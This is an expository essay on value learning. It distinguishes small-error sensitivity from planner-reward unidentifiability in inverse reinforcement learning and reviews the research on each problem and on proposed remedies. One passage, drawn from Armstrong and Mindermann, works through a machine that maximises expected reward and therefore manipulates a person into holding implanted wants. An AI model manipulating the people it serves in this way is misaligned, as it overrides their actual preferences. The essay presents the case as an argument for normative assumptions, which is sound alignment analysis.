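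A developer could go further and use a language model as the whole human model, asking it what a person with given wants would do. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared people with five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a task where participants chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and instances of the same model varied little. A learner that relied on such a model could mistake ordinary human exploration for evidence of unusual wants.

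Other recent work tries to infer the preferences of language models themselves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a short list of flaws, as Evans and colleagues did. Its model allows an agent to discount the future, look only one step ahead, choose imprecisely, repeat its last action or lapse into random choice. These flaws are fitted together with the weights the agent gives to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The data come from three games in which individual and collective interests conflict.

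Researchers can instruct language models to have particular priorities and then check whether the inferred preferences match, which is hard to do with people. Abels and colleagues used 24 such profiles, and the inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, with some divergences. An instruction only approximates a known reward, since a language model may not follow it. Behavioural models fitted in one game also helped to predict choices in the others, whereas preferences estimated from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not do so consistently. But successful prediction is weaker evidence that the fitted models separated preferences from flaws correctly, since the best predictor in Shah and colleagues' experiments had inferred almost worthless rewards.

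## How the two results differ and why they are confused

Both negative results arise because the learner has to reverse the step in which a known planner turns a reward function into a policy. Small-error sensitivity means that a slight change in the policy leads the learner to a very different reward function. Planner-reward unidentifiability means that the step cannot be reversed, because many pairs of planner and reward function lead to the same policy.

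| | Small-error sensitivity | Planner-reward unidentifiability |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The learner's human model | The observed policy |
| What varies | The person's actual planner, which is close to the model but not identical | The planner and the reward function together |
| Whether a true planner has to exist | Yes, because the model's error is its distance from the true planner | No |
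| Whether more data helps | It reduces sampling error but does not correct the model | No, because all compatible pairs predict the same data |
| Whether a better human model helps | Sometimes, though a nearly perfect one may not be enough | Yes, but behaviour alone cannot show which model is better |
| What kind of assumption removes the problem | One that stops very different reward functions from producing nearly the same behaviour | A normative assumption about what counts as a mistake or a plausible want |

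More data can even make a misspecified learner more confident in a wrong answer. In a post on misspecification in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The learner knows how unpleasant the work is and tries to infer how much she cares about finishing. One version of the learner assumes that she plans optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it is very confident that she doesn't value finishing enough to justify the unpleasant work. When she does the task, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A version that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

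If the learner has no prior reason to think the man likes either radio station more, watching more of his choices doesn't help it tell whether he favours the station he likes more (s = +1) or the one he likes less (s = −1). The odds between the two signs are the same after ten thousand choices as before the first.

The theorems on small errors assume that a true planner exists, which can be disputed. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a post by Rohin Shah, imagines two people who run businesses. One wants to make a profit, and the other wants to lose money but reliably does the opposite of what would achieve that. The commenter doubts that there is any relevant difference between them. If that is right, neither description is the true one, and it makes no sense to ask how far a human model is from the true planner. The theorems on small errors would then not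 apply, but Theorem 1 would still hold.

### Neither result implies the other

Small-error sensitivity can occur even when the learner considers a single planner and only one answer fits. For the nearly indifferent tea drinker, each choice rate corresponds to exactly one difference in value between the drinks, yet a tiny habit reverses the inferred preference.

The stakes are tiny in that case, but the scratched heating dial example shows that the error can also be large when the learner considers only one planner and there is a unique best-fitting value of θ.

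The radio listener shows the opposite combination. He chooses station A 73% of the time, so he values it either 0.99 more or 0.99 less than station B. If a slight habit raises the rate to 75%, the inferred difference changes to 1.10, again in one direction or the other. The habit causes a small error under either sign, but the learner still can't tell which station he prefers.

This stability would disappear if he were nearly indifferent, but we can exclude that case without resolving the sign. Suppose the learner knows that one station is worth at least 0.5 more to him than the other, but not which one. He must then choose station A either at least 62% or at most 38% of the time. A slight habit can't move him from one range to the other, so a learner that knew the sign would always identify the station he prefers. Without the sign, both explanations still fit his choices equally well.

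So a learner can have either problem without the other. It can also have both, for example if it doesn't know the sign and the man is nearly indifferent.

### Widening the permitted error

The two results are nevertheless connected, because they concern the same question at different levels of permitted error. Suppose the learner starts from the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, but allows the man's actual planner to produce a choice rate up to δ percentage points away from the model's prediction, whatever his rewards are. He chooses station A 73% of the time. A difference in value between the stations is compatible with his behaviour if the model's prediction for it is within δ percentage points of 73%.

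- With δ = 0, the only compatible difference is 0.99.
- With δ = 2, any difference from 0.90 to 1.10 is compatible.
- With δ = 10, the range is 0.53 to 1.59.
- Once δ exceeds 23, the range includes negative values, so the learner no longer knows which station he prefers.
- From δ = 27, the range has no upper limit.
- From δ = 73, every difference is compatible, however large and in either direction.

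Small-error sensitivity describes how fast this range grows while δ is small, and planner-reward unidentifiability describes the range once δ is large enough to admit every planner. At that point the range is the same whatever the person's behaviour, but when δ is small it depends on the behaviour. For the tea drinker who chooses tea 50.025% of the time, the direction of the preference becomes uncertain once δ exceeds 0.025 percentage points, rather than 23.

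Like the proof of Theorem 1, Hong and colleagues' proof of their negative theorem constructs a planner to fit behaviour that is already given. But their planner must also stay close to the learner's model. Without that limit, a planner that fits the behaviour exists for every reward function, as Theorem 1 states.

Steinhardt and Evans define a misspecified model as one where the truth lies outside the family of models that the learner considers. A learner that considers only one planner is almost certainly misspecified. Widening the permitted error until the learner considers every planner removes the misspecification, but the learner then can't learn anything about the reward from behaviour.

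Shah describes this trade-off in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, which recaps a sequence of posts on value learning. He begins with the hope of inferring people's mistakes and wants together, then discarding the mistakes. This is impossible without additional assumptions. One option is to assume a specific model of the mistakes, but humans are so complicated that any such model would be misspecified. Shah adds that the outcome may still be good if the model is not *too* misspecified. Whether this is true depends on small-error sensitivity, which therefore becomes a problem when one tries to solve unidentifiability by modeling the mistakes.

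### Why perfect prediction does not certify a human model

Even if small errors in the human model were harmless, a developer would still need to know that the error was small. This is hard to establish from a person's behaviour, which shows what her planner does with only one reward function, her own. Closeness to the true planner also depends on what the planner would do with other reward functions. Skalse and Abate count a perturbation of a human model as small only if it gives similar policies for every reward function, and Hong and colleagues' worst-case measure takes the largest divergence for any reward parameters in any state.

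Suppose the radio listener has s = −1 and values station A less than the other station by 0.99. A model with s = +1 still gives exactly the right probabilities for his choices if it assumes he values station A more by 0.99. The two planners would make different predictions for a man who valued station A more by 3: the planner with s = +1 predicts that he would choose it 95% of the time, and the planner with s = −1 predicts 5%. The listener doesn't have that preference, so his choices will never show which planner is correct.

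Hong and colleagues' positive theorem uses a less demanding measure, the weighted divergence, which is calculated only at the person's true reward parameters. The learner doesn't know those parameters, so it can calculate only how well the model fits at the parameters it has *inferred*. In the radio example, the divergence at the inferred parameters is zero. At the true parameters it is 0.46, because someone with his actual wants and s = +1 would choose station A only 27% of the time. The theorem still holds, since it allows an error of up to about 2.2 if the learner considers differences between −1 and 1, and the actual error is 2. But a developer who treated the perfect fit as evidence of a perfect model would expect no error.

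By the converse half of Theorem 1, a perfect fit shows only that the planner can produce the behaviour. A bad fit is more informative, because it can rule a planner out. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, an optimal planner without noise would do the task on the first day or never, so it can't explain someone who finishes on the ninth.

Watching other people doesn't solve the problem either. Even if they use the same planner with different reward functions, the learner doesn't know which reward function each person has. If half of a population chooses station A 73% of the time and the other half chooses it 27% of the time, a shared s of +1 and a shared s of −1 explain this equally well.

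Christiano considers an extreme case in a post on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The learner has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This problem is easy only compared with the real one, where data and computing power are limited, and Christiano considers even the easy problem wide open.

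Christiano argues that accuracy, the usual standard for judging a model, doesn't help here. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate her. Doing better than she does requires identifying which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and a model can predict all her actions without identifying them. He therefore regards the model of mistakes as the main part of the task, and suspects that writing one would be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

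Steinhardt and Evans show that accuracy can mislead a learner even when the data can distinguish between models. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could get every day right, but if a small flaw makes it wrong about two of the days, its accuracy falls to 98%. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the first model, which has the wrong reward function. It would predict that she would ignore a shortcut to the goal if one later appeared.

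They consider the objection that a model with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as how she goes about the task. They accept that this is reasonable, but point out that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models that used grammatical structure. Researchers had expected the opposite, because linguistic theory describes sentences as trees.

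More varied data would eventually expose the mistake in the boring task, but may not in Steinhardt and Evans's example of Bob, a long-term smoker. Bob would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including many that never arise. An assistant that respected his values might nevertheless avoid offering him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans think that people decide whether he values smoking or smokes despite his values by using their experience of addiction and their insight into what others value, which is hard to express as a formal assumption.

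They conclude that predicting people's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values. Bob's case shows why it isn't sufficient, and the boring task suggests why it isn't necessary, since the model with the right goal can be the worse predictor. They do say that predicting people's choices after long reflection or expert advice might be enough, if those choices reliably indicate what people value. But this approach relies on the assumption that reflection reveals values, because ordinary behaviour can't reveal them on its own.

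### How the two results are treated in print

The clearest case of confusion comes from a discussion of *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), which distinguishes two ways a trained system can fail in a new situation. It may lose its competence, or it may competently pursue the wrong objective. A commenter said there seems to be no principled way to divide a biased agent's behaviour into capabilities and preferences. Asked to explain, the commenter said that rationalising a suboptimal planner's policy as if the planner were optimal gives a different reward function from the original, and that this is "basically what the Armstrong + Mindermann paper says".

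That describes misspecification. The learner assumes a single wrong planner and infers a single wrong reward function, an error it could avoid by using the correct planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a learner that assumes no planner at all. Even as a claim about misspecification, the commenter's statement isn't always true, because some errors in the planner leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

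The commenter's first remark is much closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so the later summary may have been shorthand. But the person who had asked for the explanation misunderstood the result in another way, concluding that a policy "cannot be decomposed" into a planner and a reward function. The theorem implies that every policy has far too many decompositions. The commenter corrected this in *2-D Robustness*, replying that decomposition needs additional assumptions and that people have additional information all the time. For AI systems, one can use fine-tuning or prompting to test whether a failure came from a lack of ability.

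Steinhardt and Evans's treatment of Bob is a milder case. They call the problem "a more profound kind" of misspecification than the ones in an earlier post. The label is defensible, because a standard IRL algorithm that assumes noisy optimal choice has the wrong model of an addict. But the problem they describe is that two theories both predict Bob's behaviour, and even infinitely many counterfactual observations would not lead a standard algorithm to the right one. A reader going only by the word "misspecification" might expect a more accurate predictive model to help.

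Elsewhere they do separate the problems, noting that identification problems are related to misspecification but "are not the same thing". They also credit Christiano with raising similar points about misspecification on his blog. If they mean his post on easy goal inference, that describes only part of it. Christiano criticises existing models of human error for being too simple, but his main argument is that even the complete human policy would not provide a better model.

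The research papers are more careful. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mention both results in one sentence of *When Your AI Deceives You*, a version of their paper on raters who see only part of what happened. They write that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to wrong inferences about reward, citing Skalse and Abate, and that the model also can't be learned together with people's values without further assumptions, citing Armstrong and Mindermann.

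Skalse and Abate keep the two results apart by discussing earlier studies of misspecification first and then describing Armstrong and Mindermann's work as "also relevant". Their one-sentence summary of that work describes the kind of problem accurately but covers less than the paper does. It mentions the failure of a preference for joint simplicity but leaves out Theorem 1, which doesn't depend on such a preference. It also refers to learning from a single data set, which could wrongly suggest that several data sets would be enough.

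Hong and colleagues explicitly separate sensitivity from identifiability, but the identifiability they set aside is the ordinary kind. They assume that exactly one set of reward parameters fits the data best *under the person's true planner*. The radio listener satisfies this assumption whichever sign he has, because only one difference in value fits his choices under each sign. The assumption therefore doesn't rule out planner-reward unidentifiability. Hong and colleagues also say that they don't assume a learner can uncover the person's bias, so their question is separate from how to learn the planner.

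Shah's sequence includes both Christiano's post and the one by Steinhardt and Evans, and his introductory notes help distinguish their arguments. He points out that some of Steinhardt and Evans's practical worries, such as having only short-term data about each person, would disappear if the learner had the entire human policy. He writes in his note on Christiano's post that understanding people's biases seems very hard even with infinite data.

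These texts include one clear misstatement, which its writer may not have meant literally, and one use of a single word for both problems. The three research papers and Shah keep the results apart. This evidence suggests that the results are easy to confuse and that informal writing sometimes blurs them, but it doesn't show that people often confuse them. Measuring how often this happens would require checking a representative sample of the papers and posts that cite either result.

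### Why they are easy to confuse

The two results are confused partly because writers use different terms. Both results concern a reward function, a policy and a function that links them, which different writers call a planner, a behavioural model, a mistake model or a human policy. In most of these papers "misspecified" describes the human model, but Shah also applies it to a utility function that is slightly wrong about what people want. Such differences have confused readers. One asked under Christiano's post whether "easy goal inference" and Shah's "ambitious value learning" were the same problem, or whether the two writers disagreed about how hard it was. The answer was that they are the same problem once the learner has unlimited data and computing power.

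Papers on both results also begin by observing that people are systematically irrational. Hong and colleagues open with a list of biases from behavioural economics. Armstrong and Mindermann use such biases to motivate their work. In their review of earlier research, they mention that repeated suboptimal actions "throw off the inference" of a learner that assumes noisy rationality. The forum commenter's summary may have come from this remark, which makes the misspecification claim in the same paper where they later prove unidentifiability. They also call their result "irrationality-based" and write that it arises when one observes suboptimal agents.

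Irrationality plays a different role in each result. It causes misspecification directly, by making the standard human models wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 doesn't require the person to be irrational. Suppose everyone were exactly Boltzmann-rational, with the same β and the same discount rate. A learner that assumed this would have no misspecification, but if the learner assumed nothing about the planner, every reward function would still be compatible with the observed behavior. Irrationality matters to their argument because it removes the justification for assuming that people plan well.

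The conclusions also sound alike. Hong and colleagues write of "arbitrarily large errors" in the inferred reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann of "almost arbitrary regret". Both problems remain even with unlimited data, since Skalse and Abate, like Armstrong and Mindermann, assume that the learner knows the whole policy. Shah's question of whether infinite data would help therefore distinguishes both results from practical difficulties, but not from each other. A better test is to ask what would happen if the learner were given the person's exact planner. This would remove small-error sensitivity by replacing a slightly wrong model, and unidentifiability by supplying information that behaviour cannot provide.

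Ordinary reward ambiguity adds to the confusion because it is connected to both results and would remain even if the learner knew exactly how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate derive their theorem on discount rates from it, so a reader can mistake small-error sensitivity for a form of unidentifiability. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an addition to Amin and Singh's classification of ordinary ambiguity and use the same name for it. Other writers who mention "identifiability" without saying which kind usually mean the ordinary kind, as Hong and colleagues do. Steinhardt and Evans note that active learning, in which the learner chooses what to observe, can help with identification. It helps when the learner already understands how a person chooses and needs to see them face a new choice. It would not reveal the sign of the radio listener's reward if the learner could ask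 him only about stations.

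## What each result demands of a value-learning method

Because of small-error sensitivity, a value-learning method has to work even when its human model is slightly wrong. It also needs information about how a person makes decisions, and because of planner-reward unidentifiability, this information can't come from the person's behaviour.

### Restricting the possible rewards

Narrowing the set of reward functions that a learner considers leaves fewer for it to confuse. Skalse and Abate prove that this never makes a human model less robust, as long as the narrowed set contains both the true reward function and the one the learner infers. But knowing that the woman who walks to work has modest, ordinary wants would not be enough, because the results on discount rates and transition functions don't depend on people having unusual wants. For every true reward function, the learner could infer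 a very different one.

A designer can easily leave out the true reward function by accident. Suppose the learner considers only rewards for queues, croissants and greenery, but a woman goes to the bakery because a friend works there. The learner infers that she loves croissants, and it still recommends the bakery after the friend changes jobs. Hong and colleagues could avoid this mistake in their simulations because they chose the true rewards themselves, but nobody knows a real person's rewards in advance.

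### An algorithm that tolerates wrong dynamics

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that watches someone act in one environment and must then act in a slightly different one. For example, a self-driving car might learn from demonstrations in a car that handles differently. The learner doesn't know how the demonstrator's environment works and treats it as identical to its own.

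The standard method, based on maximal causal entropy, looks for rewards under which the learner would spend the same share of time in each state as the demonstrator did. A three-state example shows how this goes wrong. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step and another leads to a bad state worth −1 per step, and both states are permanent. The demonstrator always chooses the good action, but in her environment it fails 10% of the time and she ends up in the bad state. In the learner's environment the good action never fails, so the learner chooses the bad action 10% of the time to match the share of time she spent in each state. After the first step, it earns an average of 0.8 per step instead of 1.

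Viano and colleagues prove that the loss from such a mismatch is at most

γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × d

where d measures how much the outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. In the example, d is 0.2, because the good outcome is 10 percentage points less likely for the demonstrator and the bad one 10 points more likely. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 18, which is the entire difference between the best policy and the worst, so it guarantees nothing. The actual loss is 1.8.

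Their robust algorithm adds an imaginary opponent, who takes control of some of the learner's moves and always makes the worst one. The developer sets how often this happens. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the reward for each state, a policy for the learner and a policy for the opponent.
2. Calculate how much time the learner and the opponent, acting together in the learner's environment, would spend in each state.
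3. Compare this with the demonstrator's record. Lower the reward for states that they visit too often and raise it for states that they visit too rarely.
4. Work out new policies for the new rewards. The learner seeks high rewards, with a bonus for unpredictability, while the opponent seeks low ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the rewards settle, then keep the learner's policy and discard the opponent's.

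In the three-state example, an opponent who takes control 10% of the time accounts for all of the demonstrator's visits to the bad state. The learner no longer has to imitate those visits, so it always chooses the good action and loses nothing.

Viano and colleagues tested the robust algorithm on five grids, where each of the demonstrator's moves had up to a 20% chance of ending on a random square. As the demonstrator's environment became noisier than the learner's, the standard method did steadily worse, while the robust one stayed closer to the best possible performance. When the demonstrator's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because it guarded against a mismatch that was not there. The robust method also did better than the standard one on a grid with continuous positions and movements.

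The developer has to set the opponent's strength well. An opponent that is too weak leaves much of the original problem unsolved, and one that is too strong makes the learner somewhat too cautious. The main results show the best of four strengths, as measured by the true rewards, which a developer would not have. The researchers suggest using a rough estimate of the demonstrator's environment instead.

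Both the bound and the tests concern how well the learner's policy performs, not whether the inferred rewards are right, so they are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a tiny error in the transition function can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The algorithm is useful for getting a machine to do a task in a known environment, but less useful for finding out what the demonstrator cares about.

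### More evidence, inspection and caution

Another kind of evidence can distinguish between reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint that only some reward functions satisfy. Combining several pieces leaves only the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints.

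In the example with the wrong discount rate, the learner could not tell whether the woman's only reward was 1 for the first leg through the park or she also had a reward of 990 for entering the bakery and −1,000 for leaving it. It could ask her to compare just the first leg of each route. She would pick the park, by 1 to 0, if she had only the park reward, and the bakery, by 990 to 1, if she also had the bakery rewards. This works only if she ignores what comes next. If she counts the rest of the walk and discounts it at 0.99, she picks the park either way, and the learner wrongly treats her answer as evidence against the bakery rewards. Each new source of evidence therefore needs its own human model, and if one of these models is wrong, its constraint can exclude the true reward function, however good the other evidence is.

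A developer could also inspect the learned reward function. The figures of 990 and −1,000 look suspicious for a walk to work, but they may be harmless, since potential shaping can make a good reward function look odd. Planning with slightly different discount rates is a more informative check. The plan then switches from the park to the bakery under the shaped reward function, but not under the plain one. A switch shows where an error would matter, though it doesn't prove that the reward function is wrong, because some real decisions do depend on small differences in patience. Skalse and Abate recommend careful inspection but don't test how many errors it would catch.

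If several candidates remain, the machine can choose an action that does reasonably well under all of them. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback and act as if it were true. They propose minimising the largest possible loss instead. Suppose the evidence leaves two candidates:

| | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
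| Candidate B | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

A machine that picks a candidate arbitrarily serves tea or coffee and may lose 1. Juice loses 0.3 under either candidate, so the cautious machine serves juice. The 0.3 loss also measures how inadequate the evidence is for this decision. If that loss is unacceptable, the developer needs more feedback.

Lazzati and Metelli prove guarantees for an algorithm that uses this rule to estimate how much better one policy is than another, and illustrate it with a small experiment. The guarantees require the true reward function to be among the candidates, and a wrong model of the human can exclude it. A learner can allow for some error by assuming only that a person's policy is at most t worse than the best one. With t = 1, a woman who takes the park route might value the bakery route up to 1 more than the park route. A larger t makes it safer to assume that the true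 reward function is among the candidates, but also increases the largest possible loss.

Caution can even be harmful if the candidate reward functions include absurd ones. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can manipulate a person into wanting something else. Suppose she gets 10 by her ordinary wants if the machine leaves her alone. If it implants a wish for something trivially easy, she gets 9.5 by her ordinary wants and 100 by the implanted ones. The machine assigns a 1% probability to the implanted wants being the ones that count. Manipulating her then has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, compared with 10 for leaving her alone, so a machine that maximises expected reward would manipulate her. A machine that minimises its largest possible loss would do the same, because leaving her alone could lose 90 and manipulating her could lose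 only 0.5. Someone has to exclude the implanted wants beforehand, and observing her behaviour won't justify excluding them, because she does pursue them after the manipulation.

### Normative assumptions and Alice's algorithm

Excluding the implanted wants is a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share many assumptions of this kind, because people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes even though Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to humans as well as machines. The two researchers hope to find a minimal set of normative assumptions that would let a learner infer the rest from data. The known rewards and near-optimal starting point that Shah and colleagues used to train planners are early examples of such assumptions.

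Looking inside the person is another possible source of information, because Theorem 1 covers only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann return to the poker hand in which Alice's call fits both a wish for money and a wish to please Bob by letting him win. They imagine that she follows one of two algorithms:

- **Card algorithm:** estimate Alice's chance of winning from her cards and the cards on the table. Call if it is above 50%, otherwise fold.
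- **Behaviour algorithm:** estimate Alice's chance of winning from how Bob is behaving. Call if it is below 50%, otherwise fold.

Only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold would beat Alice. Using the card algorithm, she puts her chance of winning at 99.9% and calls. Using the behaviour algorithm, she takes Bob's confident betting as a sign that he has the winning pair, puts her chance below 50%, and calls expecting to lose. Anyone who could read the algorithm would conclude that she wants money in the first case and wants to please Bob in the second, even though she calls in both.

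This conclusion depends on what the variables mean. Suppose the number labelled as Alice's chance of winning in the behaviour algorithm is actually Bob's. The same algorithm then makes Alice call when Bob will probably lose, as someone who wanted money would. The label could also be right, and Alice could want money but have the comparison backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that the problem of meaning is an old one, called symbol grounding. It is harder for a human brain, which doesn't come with labelled variables. A researcher could look for brain activity that rises when Alice gets better cards, but that activity might represent her estimate of winning, her pleasure at the prospect or, if she wants Bob to win, her disappointment. To tell these apart, the researcher would already need to know something about what Alice wants.

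### Judgements of mistakes and stated wishes

A learner could instead collect people's judgements about one another's mistakes. Consider the woman who forgets that the bakery is shut on Mondays. Suppose observers say that she makes a mistake on Mondays but not on Tuesdays. These two judgements are enough to rule out all the degenerate explanations from the argument about simplicity, as well as the negated one:

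| Explanation | Monday's walk | Tuesday's walk |
|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | No mistake | No mistake |
| She wants to do exactly what she does | No mistake | No mistake |
| She hates everything she does | Mistake | Mistake |
| She hates croissants and plans skilfully to get them | No mistake | Mistake |
| She likes croissants and forgets the closure | Mistake | No mistake |

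Many other explanations would remain, and the learner would need far more judgements to choose among them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest building on people's agreement about irrationality but do not test this, and their own evidence gives reasons for caution. Researchers discovered many cognitive biases only recently, so observers had presumably overlooked those mistakes for a long time. Armstrong and Mindermann also note, citing Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), that people are partly blind to their own biases. For these reasons, and because culture and question order affect such judgements, they think a learner can't simply use a person's own account of how rational she is.

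A more basic objection to asking people what they want is that speech is also behaviour. A person's policy includes everything she would say in answer to any question, so by Theorem 1, every reward function is compatible with all her statements as well as all her other actions. She may say that she loves croissants because she does, or because she hates them and plans both what she says and where she walks to work against her own preferences.

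A learner can use people's statements once it assumes something about how people make them. Take the radio listener who usually chooses station A, either because he likes it more or because he tends to choose the station he likes less. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely, and he then says he likes station A more. If people report their preferences correctly 95% of the time, the odds are now 19 to 1 that he likes station A more. If they report them correctly only 5% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 the other way. Hearing more from him would not show which figure is right.

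The objection is correct, but it doesn't make speech useless. The assumption that people usually mean what they say is much more plausible than the assumption that they usually do what is best for them. It also covers many decisions at once, whereas a list of biases has to describe each kind of mistake separately. But someone still has to give the learner this assumption, and it is weakest where people deceive themselves.

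### Doing without a full reward function

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by using imitation learning, in which a machine copies what a demonstrator does, instead of inferring a reward function. Lazzati and Metelli measure imitation error as the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the copy. For an exact copy, this difference is zero under every reward function, so the machine needs no human model and faces neither small-error sensitivity nor planner-reward unidentifiability. They write that reward learning has so far succeeded mainly in imitation and reward design, and they attribute the lack of other uses to reward ambiguity.

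*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) lists autonomous driving, healthcare and motion planning among the successful applications of imitation. It says the main limitation is that the machine often has to work in an environment with different dynamics or additional constraints. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a machine that learns from a driver to turn right at a particular intersection. If that road is closed, the machine needs information about the purpose of the turn. Inferring that purpose requires a model of the human, which brings back both small-error sensitivity and unidentifiability. Imitation also reproduces mistakes, so an exact copy of the woman would walk to the shut bakery every Monday.

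Some research on imitation still makes assumptions about rewards. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), for example, assumes that the true reward function belongs to a given class. A method may therefore need the true reward to be among its candidates even when learning that reward is not the goal.

Following instructions is another way to avoid inferring everything a person wants. Suppose a woman tells a machine to fetch a croissant from a bakery that turns out to be closed. A machine that takes her literally returns with nothing. It needs no model of her wants, so neither problem arises. A machine that tries another shop has inferred that she cares more about the croissant than about where it comes from. That inference requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their requests, so planner-reward unidentifiability remains. Small-error sensitivity remains too, but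 it may do less damage because each instruction covers only one errand. She can correct the machine before the next one if she notices the error and can undo it.

If Bob, the long-term smoker, asks for cigarettes, an instruction-following machine brings them. The developer has avoided the question of whether Bob values smoking by deciding that his requests are final. That decision is itself a normative assumption, and people who think Bob smokes against his own values would dispute it.

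People can state some normative assumptions directly as written principles. A principle might require a machine to remind people of things they have forgotten but not to interfere with habits they would defend. Such principles address planner-reward unidentifiability by supplying information that behaviour cannot, in a form that other people can read and criticise. But someone still has to interpret the words, such as by deciding whether Bob would defend his smoking. If a developer trains a reward function on raters' judgements of whether a machine's answers follow the principles, the learner also needs a model of the raters. That model can be slightly wrong, as in RLHF, so small-error sensitivity remains possible.

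### When the normative assumption is slightly wrong

A normative assumption can make a person's wants identifiable, but the assumption may be slightly wrong. In the noisy flat example, moving in is worth 0.5 at a monthly discount rate of 0.98 and 0 at 0.99, while staying put is worth 0.3. Even if the learner has the correct rate for the woman's decisions, 0.98, it can't advise her without also determining whether all of that impatience reflects what she wants or some of it is a mistake.

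She should move if the rate that should count is 0.98, but stay if she is slightly too impatient and the rate that should count is 0.99. The right advice changes at about 0.986. Measuring her behaviour more precisely would not help, because the learner already has the rate she actually uses. The uncertainty lies in the normative assumption about which rate should count, and an error of 0.01 there can reverse the advice.

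A developer can then apply the responses to small-error sensitivity to the assumption itself. Trying both rates will at least show that the advice depends on the rate. If the machine must recommend one option, it can choose the one with the smaller worst-case loss. She could lose 0.2 by staying and 0.3 by moving, so it recommends staying. But someone also has to decide which rates to consider. If the range extends down to 0.97, she could lose 0.37 by staying, and the machine recommends moving.
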